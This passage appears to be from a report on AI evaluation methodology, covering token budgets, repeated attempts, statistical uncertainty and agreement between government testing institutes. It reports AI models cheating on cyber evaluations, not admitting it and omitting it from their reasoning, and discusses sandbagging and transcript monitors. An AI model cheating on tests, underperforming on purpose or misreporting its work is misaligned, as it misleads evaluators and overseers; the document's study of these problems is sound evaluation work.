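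The institute kept the 2.5-million cap so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without a cap, the best models solved nearly everything, and the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. A low cap can therefore be useful for measuring differences between models, but it understates what each model can do, so the capped score is misleading if read as the limit of a model's ability.

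A cap can also change which model ranks first. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. To rank the two on those benchmarks, testers have to decide whether to give each model the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or as much as it can use.

Some evidence suggests that newer models don't always get more from each token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off at some point for models from every release period. Newer models can make use of more compute before this happens, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The UK institute also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending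 on the task set. There is still a case for larger budgets, because newer models keep improving up to a higher compute limit.

### Success over repeated attempts

A low success rate can be misleading when someone can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92 per cent chance in fifty.

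By the same calculation, if testers make only ten attempts, there is a 60 per cent chance that this model fails every time and appears unable to do the task.

The formula works only if the attempts are independent and the 5 per cent applies to the task in question. Suppose a model always solves one task in a set of 20 and can never solve the other 19. Its average is also 5 per cent, but fifty attempts at each task won't increase the number it solves. Testers need the results for each task, because the average is the same in both cases.

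Measuring success over repeated attempts suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success, such as a hacker working on a stolen encrypted file or a private copy of the target's software. It doesn't suit an attack on a live network where the first failure sets off an alarm. It is also a poor measure for someone following laboratory instructions, who may need weeks and expensive materials to find out whether one version works.

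Having a model generate more answers is of little use unless the tester can identify a correct one. METR (2026) cites research in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of answers grew ten-thousandfold. Where no program could check the answers, common methods of choosing among them stopped producing better results after several hundred answers.

Where retrying is possible, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes calculating the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. One model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7 per cent of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge that involved moving between machines and using a recently published flaw, the model succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and a success cost about $965. The model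 was more than twice as likely to succeed on the harder challenge, but each success cost over four times as much. Both sums are within reach of an ordinary criminal, though the measure leaves out the risk of getting caught.

### How much effort would a real attacker make?

No real attacker has unlimited money, time and expertise, so a test with thousands of attempts, specially trained models and no refusals could show a danger that hardly anyone could cause. This could lead a government to press for restrictions that also deprive legitimate users of a useful model, or to spend its limited testing time on unlikely threats.

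Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do in general. The UK institute's elicitation protocol similarly distinguishes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A lone beginner may have a public chatbot and a few hundred dollars, while a state agency may have a team that spends months building a scaffold for a single purpose. Testers who use only the beginner's resources will learn little about what the agency could get out of the model.

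The objection is weaker against larger token budgets than against some other forms of effort. An average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, which an amateur could easily afford. Prices for the same level of performance also tend to fall, so what only a company can afford this year may be cheap next year. Removing refusals and building a good scaffold require more skill, but one person can do it and share the result with many others.

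Attackers can also work harder than testers, because they can concentrate on one target for months while a government team has to cover several dangers in the short time before a release. A generous test budget partly makes up for this. It seems reasonable to measure what a model can do with the most effort testers can make, and then estimate separately who could match that effort. If testers assume a weak attacker from the start, they may never discover what a stronger one could do.

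### Improvements after release

Even a very thorough test uses only the methods that exist at the time. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways to get more from a model with little or no change to the underlying model. People can give it more compute while it works ("inference gain"), build better software around it or fine-tune it for a narrow use ("systems gain"), or combine it with restricted assets such as classified data ("asset gain").

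A developer can test its model with the best scaffold it knows, but it can't try every scaffold that outsiders might invent later. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, for a spying campaign. Once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it for free. A private developer has even more trouble anticipating asset gains because it doesn't have the secret data. Government testers may have an advantage, but only with secrets that their own side holds.

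A pre-release finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore goes out of date, though it is the finding a government would most like to rely on. If a model fails a task, the result shows only that it couldn't do the task with the tools, budget and methods used at the time. Evidence that a model can do something mostly remains valid, because later inventions won't take away a model's ability to break into a simulated network.

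Critics can reply that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known gains from better systems came with models at or near the frontier, and no scaffold has turned a very weak model into an expert hacker. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains important, but answer that better methods also let more people reach dangerous results, even if the best possible result stays the same. They mention that a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers had it generate and combine many lines of reasoning. Both models were already far from the strongest, so the comparison supports the claim about wider access better than any claim about new dangers.

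Testers can allow for some of this in advance. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Deciding how large to make the buffer is difficult. Gains from larger token budgets follow fairly regular curves, so testers may be able to project them. New scaffolds are much less predictable, and a buffer large enough for every possible invention would cover many harmless models.

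Testers can instead test a model again after release, when a new technique appears or the price of a long attempt falls sharply. The developer of a closed model can still strengthen its safeguards or restrict access, but for an open-weight model, a second test is useful for little more than warning defenders.

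## How can an evaluator tell whether a score can be trusted?

A success is better evidence than a failure, because a failure shows only that the model didn't do the task with the methods the testers used. The model may be too weak, but it may also have been unlucky or poorly tested. High scores need checking too, because models sometimes complete a task by cheating.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists some of the assumptions behind tests of this kind. Testers assume that they have thought of all the important dangers, that their test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that many such assumptions can't yet be well justified, and that regulators should make developers state and defend them.

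### Treating elicitation as an experiment

In July 2025 AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, after spending two months standardising its own teams' methods. Until then practice had been inconsistent, and a technique that worked on one model or type of task often failed on another. The protocol is a checklist, which a team would use in roughly this order:

1. Set a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt and basic tools, so that there is something to measure later gains against.
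2. Settle on a specific type of analysis. Doing this early makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the most striking result.
3. Run a small pilot study to find faults before spending the full budget.
4. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold. Testers fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help.
5. Score the model on tasks that played no part in this work.
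6. Report the results in a common format, including the techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

Testers need to score the model on tasks they didn't use to choose the prompt, because some apparent improvements are luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. The best of the 20 prompts will typically score about 70 per cent by chance. Testers who reported that score would overstate the model's ability by about 20 percentage points. On 20 new tasks, the same prompt would score 50 per cent on average.

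The tuning tasks also have to resemble the scoring tasks. A prompt refined on short puzzles may be useless for a long attack on a network, or even make the model worse at it, a problem researchers call distribution shift. But if the two sets overlap, for example by both containing a version of the same puzzle, the score again partly measures the tuning. Researchers call this data leakage. The protocol covers both problems.

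In its example guidelines for testers, METR (2024) recommends comparing a model's scores on the practice tasks with its scores on the final tasks. If the model does much better on the practice tasks and fails in different ways on the final ones, the testers may have fitted their methods too closely to the practice set. They should then also test a less specialised version of the agent, in case the tuning has lowered the final score.

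No checklist can guarantee that testers have found the best prompt or scaffold. The UK institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of its protocol as norms that will change with experience.

### Which failures should count?

METR's guidelines give a more concrete way to decide when to stop. Testers read the records of failed attempts and ask how easily they could fix each failure.

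Some failures have little to do with ability. The software may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse the task or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR calls these failures "spurious" and wants testers to correct them wherever they appear, even in the final test. Testers can fix the fault and rerun the task, or they can count the attempt as a success, which is generous to the model, as it was for the refusals in OpenAI's biology test of Astra.

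When a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, testers have no obvious way to fix the problem. They should try to improve its performance on the practice tasks, but any such failures in the final test still count in the score. A change that helps with one task can also hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause careless mistakes elsewhere.

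Under METR's rule, testers can stop tuning once they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important. They then explain in writing why the model fell short on each task, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

METR described these rules as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. They can also be hard to apply under a deadline. The o1 snapshot's trouble with tools in 2024 looks like a spurious failure, but the two institutes made only simple repairs.

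The pattern of scores can also reveal a fault in the test. A model should do worse as tasks get harder, so one that fails many easy tasks may have a bad scaffold. If a model sometimes solves a very hard task, a lucky guess may be enough to score well on that task. METR gives the example of an agent scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. Such swings may mean that the software sometimes crashes, or that the instructions have more than one reasonable meaning.

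Testers could also lower a score on purpose by choosing which runs to repeat or exclude. METR therefore says these choices should never reduce the total, and it treats a large drop afterward as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

### How much could be luck?

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score from a few attempts is only a rough estimate. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so testers can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence.

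The table gives 95 per cent bounds for other results. The bounds are one-sided where the model always failed or always succeeded, and they assume independent attempts at the same task.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% or more |
| 0 of 59 | up to 5% |
| 0 of 299 | up to 1% |

The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The ranges for these results overlap so much that we can't tell from these results alone which version is better. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, could have a true failure rate of one in five.

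Ruling out a rare success is much more expensive. It takes 299 failures in a row to show that a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per attempt on Zero Energy, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000. They would take more than six months if run one after another, but testers can run many at once.

### Many attempts at few tasks

Most scores combine several tasks, which makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, always solving half of the tasks and never solving the others. The testers have 200 results, but the repeats add almost no information. If they treat all 200 results as independent, the standard error of the 50 per cent score is about 3.5 percentage points. If they treat the 20 tasks as a sample of the skill they want to measure, it is about 11 points. The larger figure is the right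 one for predicting how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a statistical method for data with this structure, which they developed at the UK institute. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks belong to subjects such as web hacking, and subjects belong to wider fields such as cyber security. In its simplest form, the method estimates the chance of success, p, from an equation:

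log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each X is a factor that might affect the odds, such as the difficulty of the task or the amount of reasoning the model does, and its β measures the size of the effect. The full version also makes an estimate for each group of tasks and improves it with results from related groups, a method called partial pooling. This moves an estimate based on three attempts a long way towards the average of similar tasks, but hardly moves one based on 300.

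Conventional methods such as the t-test need about 20 to 30 results per group. Partial pooling makes estimates more stable when testers have fewer than 20. AISI's summary of the *HiBayES* paper reports that partial pooling also worked on GAIA, a public set of tasks for agents, even though models solved some tasks every time and others never.

The method produces a range of plausible success rates with a probability attached, which is especially useful when a score is near a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that classes a model as worrying if it answers more than 25 per cent of a set of questions correctly. A score of 24.9 per cent would then count as harmless and 25.1 per cent as risky, though the difference is not meaningful. If a model gets 24 of 100 questions right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 34 per cent. A government would do better to ask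 how likely it is that the model's true rate is above the threshold.

But partial pooling could hide an unusual ability. If a model is bad at most biology tasks but very good at one dangerous step, the method will at first pull the estimate for that step down towards the others. Testers looking for a single dangerous skill should also examine each task separately. Partial pooling also requires testers to choose a prior, a starting assumption about the likely success rates, which affects the estimates most when there is little data.

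Another approach is to report no statistics for very small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that requires at least 15 data points. If testers applied this limit to attempts at a cyber range, ten or twelve runs would be too few. The package also favours comparing two models task by task, because differences in task difficulty then affect both models equally and largely cancel out.

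### Deciding when to stop

Repeating every task the same number of times is wasteful. A few repeats are enough for a task the model always gets right, but one it gets right half the time needs many more. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK institute for determining during the test where more attempts are worthwhile.

The tool tracks the credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with a given probability (97 per cent by default). It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a limit the tester has chosen. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 points either way. The tool can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking. It applies these rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks. If a group meets neither rule, the test runs to its planned end.

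Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the testers are looking for. So when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. With a 5-point limit, the actual interval must be narrower than 1 point.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Most had 200 questions with ten attempts at each. The tool would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores it would have produced differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

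These savings may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The experiment used public question and writing benchmarks. In the pass-or-fail setting with a low success rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, though Pilditch tested it separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the tool saves fewer attempts when the original plan has fewer to spare. A test on a cyber range may have only ten attempts to begin with, and most of them may be needed.

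Neither tool can correct a badly designed test. If a faulty scaffold or too small a token budget makes a model fail every time, further attempts produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number, and the error bars won't reveal the fault.

### When a success doesn't count

A success proves an ability only if the model completed the task in the way the testers intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The institute analysed attempts at its cyber tasks and found that every model it tested had tried to cheat in some of them, without being prompted to.

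GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Two less established outlets give lower rates for other models, with 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in 0dev's *UK AI Safety Institute Reports Cheating Behaviors in Frontier AI Models* and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview in ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. These rates are consistent with the 475 attempts per model reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), and would mean that the models tried to cheat in 67, 60 and 37 attempts respectively. With samples this size, the difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

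These rates are lower bounds, because the institute's monitoring software may have missed some cases. They also include failed attempts to cheat. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

The US centre, then called CAISI, had already searched its own records for cases in which cheating worked. In November 2025 NIST reported that such cases made up at least 0.3 per cent of attempts on Cybench, and between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent for each kind of cheating on a software benchmark. On an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, the figure was 4.8 per cent. If a model scored 40 per cent on that internal test, almost 5 points of its score could be invalid, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

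### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Its estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

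| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as proof of skill. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval excludes very little, since its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

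METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own testing.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers can find invalid successes by reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during an attempt. In its cheating study, the UK institute used a language model to search transcripts and mark suspicious attempts and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by checking it against examples they had found by hand. The institute says that staff also manually review transcripts for its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised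 the scores.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models in the study didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Transcripts also help explain low scores. Evaluators can't tell from a pass rate whether a model failed because a task was too hard or because a software fault made it impossible. In one of AISI's own tests, a setup mistake made the task unsolvable, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert. AISI has released open-source tools for reviewing transcripts. It says one of them, Transect, helps evaluators both choose which parts of an agent's work to examine and check their interpretation against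 the record.

Review takes time, which government testers often lack before a release. It may also become less effective if more capable models cheat in ways that are harder to notice. NIST therefore recommends preventing cheating where possible, by closing loopholes in the tasks and giving models clear rules. This should reduce the checking needed, but testers can close only the loopholes they have thought of.

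### Underperformance and leaked questions

A model can also score below its ability because of how it was trained, or because it behaves differently during testing. This is harder to detect than cheating, since the transcript may look like an ordinary failure. METR gave this as one reason for testers to work hard at elicitation, which would make it more difficult for a developer to make a model fail only the test tasks.

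In December 2025 the UK institute published a study that used an exercise called an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting underperformance. *The Elicitation Game*, a separate study, compared ways of recovering abilities that models had been trained to hide. Fine-tuning worked best, and the paper recommends it wherever testers can do it. If testers lack good examples to train on, the paper suggests training the model not to refuse. Combinations of prompts worked reasonably well when neither kind of training was possible.

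Testers need the developer's help to fine-tune a closed model, so they may be unable to use the strongest check on the models where they need it most. A higher score after fine-tuning shows that the earlier score underestimated what someone with the same access could get out of the model. It doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because the extra training may have taught it something new.

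Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score, because the model can answer them from memory. Private questions, like those the UK institute uses, reduce this risk. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will provide "exclusive data" for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Private questions make a result harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether the questions were sensible or the marking was fair. NIST suggests that evaluators share data on a representative part of the test and keep the rest secret. Testers should also be careful about discarding a high score because they suspect a leak, since the score might be a real sign of danger. METR asks them to find specific evidence first, such as long passages copied from an existing solution.

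### What a report has to state

There is still no complete international standard for reporting these tests. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover attacks on safeguards. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers to other guides, including one from NIST, on topics such as scaffold design.

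Testers can describe their methods even when they have to keep the tasks and transcripts secret. To judge whether a low score reflects a weak model, a reader needs to know:

- which version of the model the testers used, and how it differed from the one the public received;
- which safeguards were active, and whether a refusal counted as a failure;
- the token budget for each attempt, any other limits on time or actions, and how often the model reached them;
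- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts any task solved at least once;
- the scaffold and tools, and whether the testers had tuned them for this model or for another one;
- the time the testers had with the model and how much of it they spent on elicitation, including methods that didn't help;
- which attempts the testers excluded, repeated or rescored, for what reasons, and how much this changed the result;
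- the error bars, with an explanation of whether they cover chance differences between attempts, the choice of tasks, or both.

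## Do two evaluators who test the same model get the same result?

Two evaluators can get different results from the same model, even on school arithmetic. In autumn 2024, three government institutes gave one model the same set of word problems, and their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points.

Comparing two evaluators' results on the same model gives the most direct evidence of how good evaluators are. Nobody knows a model's true ability, so a single evaluator's score can't be checked against it. A second evaluator can at least show whether the score depends on who ran the test.

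The significance of agreement between two evaluators depends on what the second one did. If both run the same tasks and get the same score, they probably ran them correctly, though the tasks may still be a poor measure of the ability. If they use different tasks and reach the same conclusion, that conclusion is less likely to depend on the quirks of one test. But if they disagree, the reason is hard to identify because so much else differs too. Sometimes two governments publish one set of figures under both names. Readers then know that both accept the conclusion, but not whether either checked the other's work.

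### Three scores for one model

The word problems were part of the first joint exercise of the International Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Singapore and the European Union. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the three institutes' results for Llama 3.1 405B side by side. The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall.

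| Institute | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0, F1 score) | Instructions in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore and the US had even used the same eight worked examples in the arithmetic test. When the teams shared their code and records, they traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that picked out its final answer. Correcting the test reduced Singapore's error rate from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, which means that more than 60 per cent of the errors first counted against the model came from faults in the test.

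The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test to see how much this would change the scores, and the US team spent extra time improving its own. The UK's 73.3 and the US's 82.7 are both correct, since they measure the model with different amounts of help. The error bars on both scores were less than half a point, too small to reflect the more than nine points that better instructions could add.

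Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on testing in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced it that February.

### The agentic exercise of July 2025

The third exercise tested models that work as agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The US attended the Network's meeting that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but did not take part in the exercise. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), does not name the models because the aim was to study testing methods.

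One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants mostly translated tasks and marked the responses, so this half compared how participants marked more than how they tested.

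Marking was a large source of disagreement. Two language models also marked the responses, and on average one disagreed with the human markers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models were usually more lenient, for example when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. An institute that relied on them would therefore tend to rate agents as safer than an institute that used people would. The human markers also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

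Even the exercise's report contains two figures for one result. The share of English tasks in which the larger agent behaved safely is 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in France's, with no explanation of the difference.

The other half was about hacking. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench and 79 in Intercode. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings one at a time.

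| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Task set (Cybench or Intercode) | The largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved 10.5% of Cybench and 67.5% of Intercode |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompts asking for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect overall, and slightly lower scores on Intercode |
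| Removal of the Python or Bash tool | No significant effect overall, though the models used far more tokens |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Model F probably performed better at high temperatures because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore get considerably different results for Model E, but the temperature difference would barely affect their results for Model F.

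The report's summary reverses this, naming Model F as the sensitive one, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its post. Someone probably swapped the labels. The error is small, but it shows that a report with many official contributors can still be published without a thorough check.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 per cent of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues examined one case, in which the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

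The published results are grouped by model and task set, not by institute. They show how much each setting mattered, but not how closely the UK, the EU and Australia agreed when they used the same settings. That comparison would have been the most direct test of the evaluators.

### Practices agreed and questions left open

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

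- decide what a test is for before running it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the effort they put into elicitation to the purpose of the test;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make the test realistic;
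- consider different languages and cultures.

These are sensible but so general that two institutes could follow all eight and still get different scores. The members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

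By July 2026, three members had published answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators to start with quick tests and to ask which results would change someone's decision. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help an attacker or leak the test. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

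The Network's guidance from the same month, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is more specific. It separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators comparing models should always mark answers the same way, but they may use different prompts if they want to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. By this rule, the three reading scores for Llama were legitimate results of different methods, but the faulty software in the arithmetic test was a mistake.

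NAAIMES also warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in ways that materially change its abilities, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Two evaluators may believe they are testing the same model when they aren't, so they should record the host and the exact version of the test code, and keep full logs of the model's work and the marking.

One piece of the advice could make evaluators disagree when the task set is small. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. For a set the size of Cybench, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks. If two evaluators each scored a model on 10 different tasks and its true success rate was 50 per cent, their scores would typically differ by around 20 percentage points by chance. To get closer scores, they would need to use the same final tasks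 or a much larger set.

The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so members could run a test identically, get the same number, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The UK institute and the US centre (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later and updated it on 12 August. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026).

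ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

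Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is a better measure of how far it trailed the American models.

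The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models but could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the ranking compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary user could get them to do.

Readers can't use the assessment to check one institute against the other. Each result is a single figure under the joint name "UK AISI / CAISI", with no indication of which institute ran the test. The UK institute presumably ran its own network simulation, and the overall scale for comparing models follows earlier American reports, but how the institutes divided the work is a guess. Kimi K3's position on that scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

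Others can now check some of it, because ExploitBench is public and Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI said it planned to run its full set of cyber tests once the weights were out, but its list of publications shows no separate Kimi K3 report up to 26 October.

The two bodies have both tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK institute based its estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability partly on this model. The US centre put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models. These estimates are fairly close, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The American estimate combines nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and natural science, so both estimates could be right if the model is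 further behind in those fields than in hacking.

### Developers' figures and governments' figures

There are few clean comparisons between a developer's score and a government's, especially for hacking and biology. Government institutes keep many of their tasks secret, so developers can't run them. Developers have private tests too, and the two sides may test different versions of a model or use different safeguards. The UK institute's findings in GPT-6 Astra's system card included no ability scores to compare with OpenAI's.

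The clearest public cases are American tests of Chinese open-weight models, which evaluators can run without the developer's help. According to NIST, CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended, including maximum reasoning. This is good evidence that DeepSeek reported that score accurately and that CAISI set the model up properly.

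DeepSeek V4 nevertheless looked stronger in the developer's evaluations than in CAISI's. This is probably partly because CAISI included two sets of tasks that the model couldn't have seen in training. Agent tests also leave more room for differences than science questions do. CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software, and limited each attempt at a software benchmark to 500,000 "weighted" tokens, a measure it defined in an earlier report. A developer with a specialised scaffold or a higher token limit could get a higher score from the same model.

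The report on GLM-5.2 by CAISI uses both CAISI's own figures and those of the developer, Z.ai. CAISI found that the model did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had built. A model that does well on public benchmarks but badly on a new one may have been trained on problems similar to the public ones. The new benchmark may also require different skills, so the result doesn't prove that Z.ai's figures were inflated.

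Scores from a single institute can have the same problem. CAISI enlarged one of its question sets before testing another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in its earlier report.

### How agreement can mislead

Two evaluators can agree because they have made the same mistake. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are correlated, the chance is higher:

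P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

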